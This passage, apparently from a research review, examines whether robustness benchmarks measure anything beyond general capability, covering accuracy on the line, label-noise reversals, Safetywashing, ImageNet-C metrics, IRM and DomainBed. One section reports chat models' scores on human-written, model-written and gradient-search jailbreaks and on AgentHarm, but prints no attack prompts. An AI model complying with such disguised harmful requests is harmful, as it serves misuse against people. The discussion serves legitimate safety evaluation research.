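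Results are more mixed when questions are reworded. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) measured how often a model gave the same answer to paraphrased versions of a question. Among models with 16 to 150 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were also more consistent (a correlation of 0.79), but among models with up to 15 billion, they were less consistent (−0.51). This doesn't contradict the relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data, because a weak model can be consistent by giving the same wrong answer every time.

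A model with high accuracy on familiar data can still lose accuracy on new data. In *OODBench* (2026), a test of models that take both images and text, GPT-4o's accuracy was 86.7% on familiar data, 74.9% on one out-of-distribution set and 58.9% on a harder one. Scores for a few such models can't establish or refute a trend. A more basic problem with the strongest commercial models is that outsiders usually don't know the training data, so they can't tell which test is the familiar one.

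### Shifts that break the line

Miller and colleagues also found clear exceptions. In Camelyon17, the tumour-detection dataset with slides from several hospitals, models with about 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on a new one. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove this spread. Accuracy on the familiar hospitals was almost no help in choosing a model for the new one.

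Another exception was simple random static added to CIFAR-10 pictures, where $R^2$ was only 0.44. When the researchers gave the static the same covariance as the pictures, so that it varied most in the directions where the pictures vary most, $R^2$ rose to 0.93. A plausible reason is that ordinary static is equally strong in every direction, so it hides fine details that vary little between pictures. Models that depend on those details would then lose more accuracy than other models that did equally well on familiar pictures.

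The relation is loose in these cases, but it can also be negative. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) tested ten pretrained networks on Camelyon17. They retrained only the last layer of each network, many times, from different random starting points and for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to have lower accuracy at the new hospital. The differences in familiar accuracy were small, so the researchers also trained versions with an added penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. These versions covered a wider range of familiar accuracy and made the pattern much clearer. Accuracy on both tests rose together up to a point, after which further gains on familiar data came with losses on new data.

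Earlier studies could easily have missed this. When Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together, keeping only the ordinary models trained for ten passes, the points formed a rough vertical band and the downward slopes were no longer visible. They also found some inverse correlation on four of five other datasets, including one of birds photographed against land or water backgrounds. The background is a spurious feature in that dataset, so a model that relies on it more can gain accuracy on familiar data but lose accuracy after the shift. When that happens, a team that picks its final model by accuracy on familiar data, as is common, would discard the versions that do best after the shift.

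The exceptions seem to persist in larger collections of models. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to predict how models will rank on new data without knowing the right answers. One method uses how often models agree with each other, because agreement on new data often follows a line when plotted against agreement on familiar data, as accuracy does. Its predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.996 with the true one on the recreated ImageNet test, but −0.637 on Camelyon17 and −0.530 on a chest X-ray dataset scored on its worst subgroup. This evidence is indirect because the method uses agreement instead of accuracy on familiar data, but it fails on much the same datasets.

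A strong positive relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data can also hold for a dataset as a whole but fail within parts of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found coherent subsets of widely used shifted datasets on which the relation breaks down. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* attributes the problem to the choice of datasets.

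### How wrong labels can reverse the slope

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) identified one way ordinary training can produce a downward slope. It requires both label noise (wrong answers in the training data) and nuisance features (details irrelevant to the task).

1. Some training examples have the wrong label, such as a cat labelled "dog".
2. The features that really define the answer point to "cat", so they can't account for the label. A model that keeps training until it reproduces every label has to memorise this one through nuisance features, such as a mark in the corner of the picture.
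3. Over many wrong labels, the model comes to give a little weight to many nuisance features. On familiar data this may cost hardly any accuracy.
4. The shift leaves the real features alone but changes the nuisance features. If it pushes many of them against the right answer, their small effects add up and can outweigh the real features.
5. More training data improves familiar accuracy, but at a constant rate of wrong labels it also gives the model more of them to memorise. The models that do best on familiar data can then be the ones that depend on the most nuisance features and do worst after the shift.

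Sanyal and colleagues proved a version of this for linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight and answer "positive" if the total is above zero. Suppose a correct positive example has total $m$, the model uses $n$ nuisance features, each with a weight of size at least $\tau$, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the shift pushes against those weights. The average total after the shift is then at most

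$$m - \gamma\,\tau\,n$$

As an invented example, suppose $m$ is 2, every nuisance weight is 0.01 and $\gamma$ is 1. With 100 nuisance features, the total falls to 1 on average, and the answer is usually still right if the shift varies little. With 400, the total falls to −2 and the answer is usually wrong. Sanyal and colleagues prove that once the average push exceeds the original total, the chance of an error is at least $1 - e^{-\Gamma}$, where $\Gamma$ grows with the number of nuisance features.

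They also produced the reversal in trained networks. One experiment used handwritten digits whose colour was a spurious feature. When few labels were wrong, accuracy after the shift rose with accuracy before it, but when many were wrong, it fell as accuracy before the shift rose. In another experiment, they trained more than 400 models on satellite pictures in which the region was a spurious feature, and corrupted labels with probability 0.5. The slope relating the two accuracies was negative for models that had memorised all the noisy labels. It was positive when the labels were clean, and less strongly positive when training on noisy labels stopped before the model had memorised them all.

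So spurious features alone did not reverse the slope in these experiments. Corrupting half the labels is also extreme, and the results show that a reversal is possible but not that it is common. They also show that more data does not always help, since larger datasets lowered accuracy after the shift in the linear experiments with label noise.

### What the line proves about premise 1

Premise 1 has strong support on the shifts where models fall close to the line. On those shifts, accuracy on familiar data explains nearly all of the difference in accuracy on new data among ordinary models trained on the same data. This support doesn't extend to Camelyon17 or to cases where a cue reverses its meaning, which are closer to the pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise hospitals.

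Accuracy on familiar data is also narrower than general capability. Each point on Miller and colleagues' satellite plot shows one model's accuracy on two sets of satellite pictures. The language-model results come closer to measuring general capability, since they relate loss on general text to loss on a range of tasks. Fully establishing premise 1 would require comparing robustness scores with a measure of capability that covers many unrelated tasks.

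The correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data also doesn't show which one causes the other. Learning features that still work in new settings might improve accuracy on familiar data, in which case robustness research could be making systems more capable. But the experiments that varied one factor at a time give some support to a common cause, because longer training and more data raised both accuracies, and neither is specifically a robustness method.

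## Whether robustness benchmarks measure anything besides general capability

Accuracy on one set of pictures is a narrow measure of general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) built a broader measure for language models and checked how closely scores on a range of safety benchmarks, including several for robustness, follow it. The title refers to presenting capability gains as progress on safety. This is easy when benchmark scores rise with capability, because a developer can improve them just by training a larger model. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who had earlier proposed the safety-capabilities balance, co-wrote the paper.

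### How *Safetywashing* measured capability

For the main analysis, Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 language models on 12 capability benchmarks, which included school arithmetic, competition mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. The models were fine-tuned for chat or following instructions, and ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to a Falcon model with 180 billion. The researchers put the scores in a matrix $B$ with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled each column to mean 0 and variance 1 so that benchmarks with more spread-out scores would not count for more.

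They then computed the first principal component. This is a list of weights $w_j$, one per benchmark with squares that add up to 1, chosen to make the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible. A model's capability score is its weighted total:

$$\text{capability}_i = \sum_j B_{ij}\, w_j$$

Models that do well on one of these benchmarks tend to do well on the others, so the score is close to an overall average. The score accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. Llama 3 70B scored 4.58, Llama 2 7B scored −1.86, and the smallest Qwen model scored −7.56.

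For each safety benchmark, they reversed the scale where necessary so that higher meant safer, and then calculated the Spearman correlation with the capability score. This correlation uses only the order of the models. If there are $n$ models with no ties, and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on robustness. Four of them differ by one place, so the squared rank differences sum to 4 and $\rho$ is 0.8, or 80% in the paper's notation. The value ranges from −100% for reversed orders to 100% for identical ones.

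The average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 67.5%, so a robustness benchmark whose correlation with capability is near that level is about as distinct from capability as one capability test is from another. Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 40% as low.

For image classifiers, the capability score was ImageNet accuracy, so the image results compare accuracy on two sets of images, as in the work on accuracy on the line. Only the language results use the broader measure.

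### Results for robustness benchmarks

| Test | What the model faces | Models | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that classifiers find hard | 63 standard image classifiers | 97.9% |
| Gradient-based attack on ImageNet | Small changes computed against each classifier | 64 image classifiers, all but one adversarially trained | −41.8% |
| ANLI | Inference questions written to fool earlier models | 26 chat models | 81.5% |
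| AdvGLUE | Language tasks with typos, paraphrases and distracting text | 26 chat models | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Similar tasks with stronger automated word changes | 26 chat models | 45.8% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Harmful requests in disguise | 26 chat models | −31.4% |
| Jailbreaks written by a language model | Harmful requests in disguise | 26 chat models | −42.8% |
| Jailbreaks found by gradient search | Harmful requests with added text | 26 chat models | −28.4% |

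AdvGLUE is an altered version of GLUE, a standard set of language tasks. The unaltered GLUE tasks it draws on had a 61.7% correlation with capability, and the alterations did not make the test more distinct from a test of capability.

Scores on fixed sets of hard examples probably track capability because of how people collect the examples. ANLI was built by looking for questions that fooled the best models of the time, such as BERT-Large. Later models have different weaknesses, so the same questions no longer target them. The questions are still difficult, though, and more capable models answer more of them correctly. Ren and colleagues allow that ANLI and ImageNet-A may have measured something distinct from general capability in earlier models.

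An attack adapted to the model searches again, for each new classifier, for the input change that most increases that classifier's error, as in the inner step of adversarial training. A more accurate classifier is therefore not tested on the same changes as a less accurate one, and its higher accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't necessarily protect it.

The −41.8% correlation may mostly reflect how the models were trained, so it doesn't show that capability makes classifiers easier to attack. Many of the 64 models were copies of the same network trained against attacks of different strengths, and training against stronger attacks tends to make a classifier more resistant but less accurate on clean pictures. Adding ordinary classifiers wouldn't have helped much, because nearly all of them score close to zero against an attack this strong. The figures for ImageNet-A and the gradient-based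 attack also come from different sets of models, so the gap between them is not a controlled comparison.

The jailbreak results need another explanation, because those prompts were fixed too. Others had prepared them, and Ren and colleagues didn't adapt them to each model. A model passes ANLI by working out the right answer, but it passes a jailbreak test by not giving a harmful one, which takes no extra knowledge. A very weak model may pass because it can't produce a usable harmful answer. This could be why the correlations with capability were much more negative (−61.5% to −79.2%) among base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. For harmful requests without a jailbreak, the correlation was −65.5% among base models and −18.2% among chat models.

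With only 26 models, a rank correlation must exceed about 39% in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Only one of the three jailbreak correlations for chat models meets that threshold. It is therefore safer to conclude that resistance to jailbreaks did not improve with capability than that it got worse. All the chat models were also open models available by 2024, and companies may protect current models differently.

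These results give premise 1 some of the broader support it needed, at least for fixed tests of unusual or altered text. They count against premise 3, because resistance to jailbreaks and adaptive attacks did not simply increase with capability. But the study did not test corrupted images, data from new hospitals or domain generalization, so it covers only part of robustness research.

### The ImageNet-C metric that later work dropped

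Ren and colleagues say that early research on corrupted images used metrics that controlled for capability, but later work moved to evaluations more correlated with capability. For the early work, they cite Hendrycks and Dietterich's *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), which introduced ImageNet-C. This benchmark applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, to ImageNet test pictures at five levels of severity.

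Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The basic metric, corruption error, divides a classifier's total error by that of AlexNet:

$$\text{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

This adjusts for the fact that some corruptions are harder than others, but not for how accurate the classifier was to begin with. The relative version subtracts each classifier's error on clean pictures first:

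$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

Each metric is then averaged over the 15 corruptions. In an invented example, AlexNet's error is 44% on clean pictures and averages 80% on foggy ones, while a newer network's rises from 24% to 60%. The newer network's corruption error is 60/80, or 0.75, which looks like a clear gain in robustness. But its relative corruption error is 36/36, or 1, because fog raises both networks' error by 36 percentage points. Hendrycks and Dietterich reported negligible changes in relative robustness between AlexNet and the much more accurate ResNet classifiers.

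The relative metric also has a weakness, because a classifier can improve on it by being bad at clean pictures. One whose error rises from 60% on clean pictures to 78% in fog would score 0.5, even though it makes more mistakes in fog than the newer network does. Effective robustness has the same problem, as with method N in the earlier example, which is a reason to report accuracy alongside any metric that controls for it.

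The choice of formula matters just as much for measuring a model's confidence. Across image classifiers, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a correlation of 98.5% with accuracy, while a direct measure of calibration error had one of only 15.2%. If $p_c$ is the share of answers that are right among those given with confidence $c$, the Brier score splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p_c - c)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[p_c(1-p_c)\big]$$

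The first part is the calibration error. The second shrinks as answers become reliably right, which explains the high correlation with accuracy.

Researchers can avoid this confusion by testing every method on the same model. But Ren and colleagues think that norms like this are weak, because once a benchmark becomes popular, researchers face strong pressure to raise the score by any means, including using a more capable model. They prefer metrics that control for capability by design.

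### What a correlation across models leaves open

A correlation between capability and robustness across models doesn't show how a method affects any one model. Suppose six models have capability scores of 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and each one's robustness score is 10 points higher than its capability score. The correlation is 100%. If a new method adds 8 points of robustness to every model without changing capability, the correlation is still 100%, even though the whole gain is separate from capability ($D$ is 8 in the terms of the safety-capabilities balance).

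A high correlation between robustness and capability could even result from successful robustness research. Ren and colleagues consider a case in which a widely adopted technique makes adversarial robustness rise with capability. Robustness would then look like a by-product of scaling, even though it depended on a technique that robustness researchers had invented.

The choice of models can also change the answer. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) audited four benchmarks for the safety of AI agents, using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model judges whether recorded agent behaviour was unsafe. Another, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent carries out. Across seven models, accuracy on R-Judge's harmless records had a correlation of −0.64 with safety on AgentHarm, which looked like a trade-off between two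 kinds of safety. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02.

Small samples often produce such patterns by chance. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18 models, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Even the correlation across all 18 was unstable, ranging from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer's models were left out.

Those figures compare two safety scores, but the same R-Judge measure's correlation with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, also changed, from 0.85 for the first nine models to 0.16 for 20 models. A researcher who stopped at nine would have concluded that the measure mostly reflected capability.

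Ren and colleagues used more models, but not all of them were independent. Eight of the 26 chat models were different sizes of the same Qwen model. Larger versions of a model tend to be better at most things, which could make the correlation stronger than it would be among models from different developers.

The way of scoring matters too. On the same R-Judge records, balanced accuracy, which averages performance on safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, against 0.16 for performance on harmless records alone. R-Judge's official score, F1, has a more basic flaw. If a share $\pi$ of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores

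$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. A score can therefore be a poor measure of safety even when it isn't a measure of capability.

The audit also has some evidence of a safety property distinct from capability. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for scores on two knowledge tests, safety on AgentHarm still had a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to a separate set of jailbreaks, across 19 models. The interval is wide (0.17 to 0.97), and AgentHarm and the jailbreak set both score compliance with harmful requests, so some agreement is expected. But knowledge doesn't seem to explain the agreement, which fits the negative jailbreak correlations in *Safetywashing*.

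Finally, a benchmark that tracks capability may still measure something important. Suppose three driving systems score 60, 70 and 80 on general capability and avoid 5%, 10% and 15% of obstacles in fog. The correlation is perfect, but only the fog test shows that none of the three should drive in fog. Ren and colleagues address where safety researchers should put their effort, and they advise against working on problems that scaling is likely to fix. But a regulator deciding whether to allow a car on the road needs to know how well it drives today, whatever the cause.

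### Benchmarks that cannot test for spurious features

The correlations bear on this question only if robustness benchmarks contain the failures researchers care about. Olawale Salaudeen and three co-authors dispute that they do in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* On many popular benchmarks for out-of-distribution generalization, ordinary training (ERM) often gets the highest accuracy after the shift, and models that are more accurate before the shift are usually more accurate after it too, a pattern called accuracy on the line. If the shift had made a spurious feature misleading, relying on that feature should have raised a model's accuracy before the shift and lowered it afterwards. The paper concludes that these benchmarks don't include harmful changes in spurious features, and so can't test whether a method resists them.

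Coloured digits make the argument concrete. Hwang, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization*, describe a dataset in which the task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. A model that uses only shape is therefore right 75% of the time. Colour is a spurious feature that predicts the label more or less well depending on the data source. Consider two models, one of which uses only shape and the other only colour:

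| Share of labels that colour predicts | Shape-only model | Colour-only model |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 90% |
| 80% | 75% | 80% |
| 10% | 75% | 10% |

A benchmark that trains on the first source and tests on the second does contain a shift in a spurious feature, colour. But the colour-only model is more accurate than the shape-only model on both sources, so the models rank the same on new data as on familiar data. The benchmark would therefore reward the reliance on colour that it was meant to detect. The shape-only model is more accurate only on a source where colour is right less than 75% of the time.

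*Spawrious* (2023) found the same gap in DomainBed, a widely used suite of seven domain-generalization datasets, where only the coloured digits have an explicit spurious correlation built in. The satellite pictures in WILDS test whether a model still works on photographs taken some years later, but they do not reverse a cue from training. The standard datasets may also be too easy for modern models. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that their sources were not well separated and that CLIP scored highly without any training on the task. The paper suggests that CLIP's pretraining data may have included similar pictures.

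Results can look quite different when researchers deliberately add a harmful cue. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added one to medical data and found that special methods clearly beat ERM only when the cue was extremely strong in training. ERM then relied on the cue completely and did worse than chance once it reversed. The special methods still did poorly compared with a model trained on data without the cue, so they only partly fixed the weakness the test revealed.

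The argument about misspecified benchmarks doesn't show that harmful reversals are common. Many of the WILDS shifts come from practice, and if most real shifts leave useful cues in place, a benchmark that reflects this is a fair test of ordinary use. Researchers also risk circular reasoning if they count a benchmark as valid only when ERM fails on it. But the pneumonia detector and the tumour slides show that harmful cases do occur, and a model with a good average over milder shifts can still fail at a hospital that has one of them.

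Accuracy on the line doesn't prove that a dataset has no spurious features, either. In the coloured-digit experiment by Sanyal and colleagues, colour predicted the label less reliably after the shift, yet the slope was positive when few labels were wrong. A positive slope shows only that the change in the cue didn't hurt the better models enough to reverse the models' ranking.

### Failures hidden by pooled results and averages

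In a later paper, Salaudeen and colleagues used a method called OODSelect to search shifted data for subsets where accuracy on the line does not hold. According to *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an article from MIT's medical-engineering institute, IMES, they trained thousands of models on familiar data, ran them on the shifted data and looked for groups of examples that the most accurate models tended to get wrong. They separated out the examples that models most often got wrong, so that they would not mistake pictures that are simply hard to classify for evidence of a misleading cue.

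The subsets that Salaudeen and colleagues found sometimes made up more than half of the shifted data, and on them the relation was reversed. A made-up case shows how the total can hide this. Say a benchmark has 1,000 shifted pictures, and model B is more accurate than model A on familiar data:

| Pictures | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|
| 600 ordinary | 420 (70%) | 510 (85%) |
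| 400 with a misleading cue | 240 (60%) | 200 (50%) |
| All 1,000 | 660 (66%) | 710 (71%) |

Model B is more accurate overall but less accurate on 40% of the pictures. If those pictures come from one group of patients, switching to B would harm that group even though the reported accuracy would improve.

A search like this selects examples for breaking the pattern, so it will always turn up some by luck. But the subsets were large and their examples had recognisable things in common, so luck is probably not the whole explanation. It is less clear how often the problem occurs. The preprint called the positive correlation "often" an artifact of pooling different kinds of examples, whereas the published abstract states only that it "can be" one. The 97.9% for ImageNet-A is also a pooled result, so it could hide groups of photographs on which better classifiers do worse.

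Averaging over data sources can similarly hide a failure. Domain-generalization researchers usually hold out each source in turn, train on the others, and report the average error across the held-out sources. But the stated aim of much of this research is low error on the worst source, including sources nobody has collected. To compare the two measures, Hwang and colleagues made 101 versions of the coloured digits, with colour ranging from always wrong to always right, and tested 14 training algorithms from DomainBed. ERM was about as good as the best algorithm on average error, but much worse on worst-case error over all 101 versions.

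They proposed a replacement that adds the gap between the worst and best held-out errors to the worst one. With $N$ sources, it is

$$\text{worst} + \frac{\text{worst} - \text{best}}{N-2}$$

Suppose one algorithm has errors of 5%, 10%, 15% and 50% on four held-out sources, and another has 24%, 25%, 25% and 26%. The first has the lower average error (20% against 25%) but does worse on the new measure, scoring 72.5 against 27, where lower is better. The measure includes a term for the spread of errors because the worst source seen so far is probably not the worst that exists, and a wide spread suggests that a new source could be much worse. The measure gives an upper limit on the true worst error only if the observed errors approach the true extremes quickly enough as sources are added.

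In 36 comparisons on the coloured digits, choosing by average error found the truly best algorithm 9 times, and choosing by the new measure found it 25 times. In the worst cases, choosing by average error raised the true worst error by around 70 percentage points. On tinted photographs of cats and dogs, it raised that error by 39.3 points, compared with 10.1 for the new measure.

The difference was much smaller on two standard domain-generalization benchmarks, which Hwang and colleagues expanded with blur, noise and other corruptions instead of a misleading colour. The new measure ranked the algorithms more accurately than the average did in all 12 runs, but in nine of them its correlation with the true ranking was higher by less than 0.1. So average scores seem to hide ERM's weakness mainly when the data contain a cue that can reverse. If a benchmark has no such cue, researchers need different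 data to reveal the weakness, because a better formula can't.

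## What robustness algorithms added, and what larger and broader data added

Premise 2 is that robustness research, and not only scaling, has produced much of models' performance under distribution shift. Experiments that change the training algorithm or the training data provide more direct evidence about this than correlations between benchmarks, which can't test it. Most of the useful experiments used image classifiers from 2019 to 2023, which were far smaller than today's largest models.

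### Invariant risk minimization

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) proposed a training method, IRM, to keep a model from relying on spurious features. Suppose a developer has pictures of cows from two countries, and the cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% from the other. Ordinary training (ERM) pools the pictures and so loses the information that the link between cows and grass varies. IRM keeps the two sources, called environments, separate and looks for features that have the same relation to the answer in both.

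Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with three numbers, generated in order:

$$X_1 \sim N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + N(0,1)$$

The task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$, which is one of its causes, and $X_2$, which is an effect of it. The variance $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The best linear formulas are:

| Inputs used | Environment with $\sigma^2 = 10$ | Environment with $\sigma^2 = 20$ |
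|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | $1.00\,X_1$ | $1.00\,X_1$ |
| $X_2$ only | $0.95\,X_2$ | $0.98\,X_2$ |
| Both | $0.09\,X_1 + 0.91\,X_2$ | $0.05\,X_1 + 0.95\,X_2$ |

Only the formula that uses $X_1$ alone is the same in both environments, but it is much less accurate in training. In the first environment its mean squared error is 10, compared with about 0.9 for the formula that uses both inputs, so ERM puts nearly all the weight on $X_2$. If a new environment sets $X_2$ to a million regardless of $Y$, ERM's predictions will be off by almost a million, while the formula with $X_1$ alone will work as well as before.

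To apply this to pictures, IRM splits the model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into an answer. If $R^e$ is the average error in environment $e$, the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every } e$$

Minimizing the sum alone is ordinary training. The constraint also requires $w$ to be the best possible classifier for those features in each environment separately. A representation that includes grass will usually violate the constraint, because the best weight on grass differs between the two countries.

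This problem is hard to solve, since checking each constraint means solving another optimization problem. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore fix the classifier at the number 1 and add a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1} R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\big\|^2 \Big]$$

The gradient measures how quickly the error in environment $e$ would change if all of the model's outputs were scaled up or down slightly. If it is zero in every environment, no small rescaling would reduce the error in any of them. The number $\lambda$ sets how much training accuracy can be lost to bring these gradients closer to zero.

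IRM relies on an assumption about the training environments. They must differ enough to expose the spurious features, while the relation between the real features and the answer must stay the same. Two random halves of one dataset would not work, because grass would predict cows equally well in both. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that features which are invariant in training are invariant everywhere if the environments are diverse enough and number more than

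$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs and $r$ is the number of independent features the representation keeps. With 100 inputs and 10 features, a developer would need more than 100 environments. Arjovsky and colleagues called this result pessimistic, since two environments were often enough in their experiments, but they could not prove a similar guarantee for non-linear models.

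"Invariant Risk Minimization" compares IRM with ERM on the coloured digits from the previous section. Both methods were trained on the two sources where colour predicts 80% and 90% of the labels, then tested on the one where it predicts only 10%. ERM's accuracy fell from 87.4% in training to 17.1% in the test. IRM scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test, close to the 73.0% of a network that saw only grey digits. Compared with ERM, IRM was almost 17 points less accurate on familiar data and about 50 points more accurate on new data. If this result held widely, it would be strong evidence against premise 3, because the method made the model more robust but worse at the task it was trained on.

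Later theory gave reasons to doubt that it would. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studied data in which some features have a fixed relation to the answer and $d_e$ others have a relation that varies between environments. In the linear case, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more than $d_e$ training environments. With $d_e$ or fewer, its solution relies on features whose relation to the answer varies. This condition is hard to meet, because X-rays from different hospitals could differ in dozens of ways, and the pneumonia study had data from only three institutions.

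In the non-linear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that some predictor nearly satisfies IRM's objective and looks almost ideal on the training data, yet gives the same answers as ERM on nearly all examples from a sufficiently different environment. If the varying features' correlation with the label reverses in that environment, the predictor's accuracy is close to zero. A good score on IRM's objective therefore does not guarantee robustness, although the proof shows only that such a predictor exists, and training might not find it.

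The simplified penalty can also make IRM fail. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes a case in which two environments contain enough information to find the right features, but a simplified version of IRM fails to identify them because it uses a different notion of invariance. Researchers have continued to refine the approach, for example in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025).

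### Nine algorithms with equal tuning

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested whether IRM and similar algorithms beat a well-run version of ordinary training (ERM). Earlier papers had used different networks and tuning, so their results were hard to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both co-written the IRM paper, built a test suite called DomainBed and used it to compare nine algorithms, including ERM. Each algorithm got the same networks, the same data augmentation (random changes to the training pictures, such as crops and altered colours) and the same number of tuning attempts. DomainBed's seven datasets include photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and wildlife pictures from different locations.

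For every algorithm and every source held out for testing, they trained networks with 20 random combinations of settings. They repeated the entire study three times, for a total of 45,900 networks. They also compared three ways of choosing the final model from the 20:

| Data used to choose the model | ERM, average | IRM, average | Best average of the nine | ERM on coloured digits | IRM on coloured digits |
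|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare pictures from the training sources | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training source in turn, left out of training | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Pictures from the test source | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

With the first way of choosing, only two algorithms had a higher average than ERM's 67.0%. CORAL, which matches the mean and covariance of the features across sources, reached 67.2%, and a version of mixup reached 67.1%. Both leads are too small to matter. The other six algorithms scored between 65.5% and 66.8%.

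ERM also beat the best published results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz could find on four of the datasets, by 0.8 to 2 points. They suspected that the gains came mainly from a larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning, all standard ways to improve accuracy on familiar data. So ordinary training could probably have matched the gains that earlier papers attributed to special algorithms. This counts against premise 2 and gives some support to premise 1.

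The coloured digits are an exception. Choosing the model using pictures from the test source raised IRM's accuracy from 51.8% to 70.2%, but ERM's only from 52.0% to 58.5%. (These are averages over three versions of the test, each with a different colour setting held out, so they are not comparable with the 66.9% in the original IRM paper.) A likely reason, which Teney and colleagues pointed to, is that choosing models by their accuracy on familiar data discards the versions that do best after the shift. IRM could produce a robust model, but developers would need labelled examples from the new source to recognise it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider using such examples a valid way to run a benchmark, since the new source is supposed to be unseen.

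IRM's whole lead over ERM in the last row also comes from the coloured digits. On the other six datasets, IRM's average was 1.8 points lower than ERM's. DomainBed shows that special algorithms added little on the field's usual benchmarks, but it is weaker evidence about cues that reverse, because those six datasets have no misleading cue built in.

### Further gains from ordinary training

Ordinary training still had room to improve. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023), in *ERM++*, tuned parts of it that DomainBed had left fixed, on five of the same datasets:

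1. They trained until accuracy on spare pictures stopped improving, instead of for a fixed number of steps.
2. They then retrained the model with the spare pictures included.
3. They started from better pretrained weights.
4. They trained the new final layer alone for a few hundred steps before adjusting the rest of the network.
5. They averaged the network's weights over the course of training.

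With a ResNet-50 network, ERM++ raised average accuracy from the old ERM baseline's 64.2% to 68.9%, a gain of 4.7 points, although the abstract describes it as over 5%. The best earlier combination of special methods in Teterwak and colleagues' comparison had reached 68.1%, 3.9 points above the old baseline. That combination included MIRO, which keeps a network's features close to those it learned in pretraining. Adding MIRO to ERM++ raised accuracy by only half a point, so a large part of the earlier advantage had come from comparison with a weak baseline.

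However, ERM++ draws partly on robustness research. Its better starting weights for ResNet-50 came from a network trained with AugMix, an augmentation method designed to make image classifiers robust. It also uses weight averaging, which domain-generalization researchers had already studied. ERM++ is therefore good evidence that developers don't need a special training objective like IRM's, but not that they can do without robustness research altogether.

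The results for large pretrained models are similar. With ViT-B, a vision transformer, average accuracy was 61.1% for the ERM baseline and 78.6% for ERM++. ERM++ matched two specialized methods, one that uses a large pretrained text model (78.5%) and one that keeps updating the model on test data (78.6%). Much of the gain over ERM may have come from the starting weights, because ERM++ used DINOv2, a strong pretrained vision model. Careful fine-tuning of a good pretrained model may therefore work as well as a specialized method.

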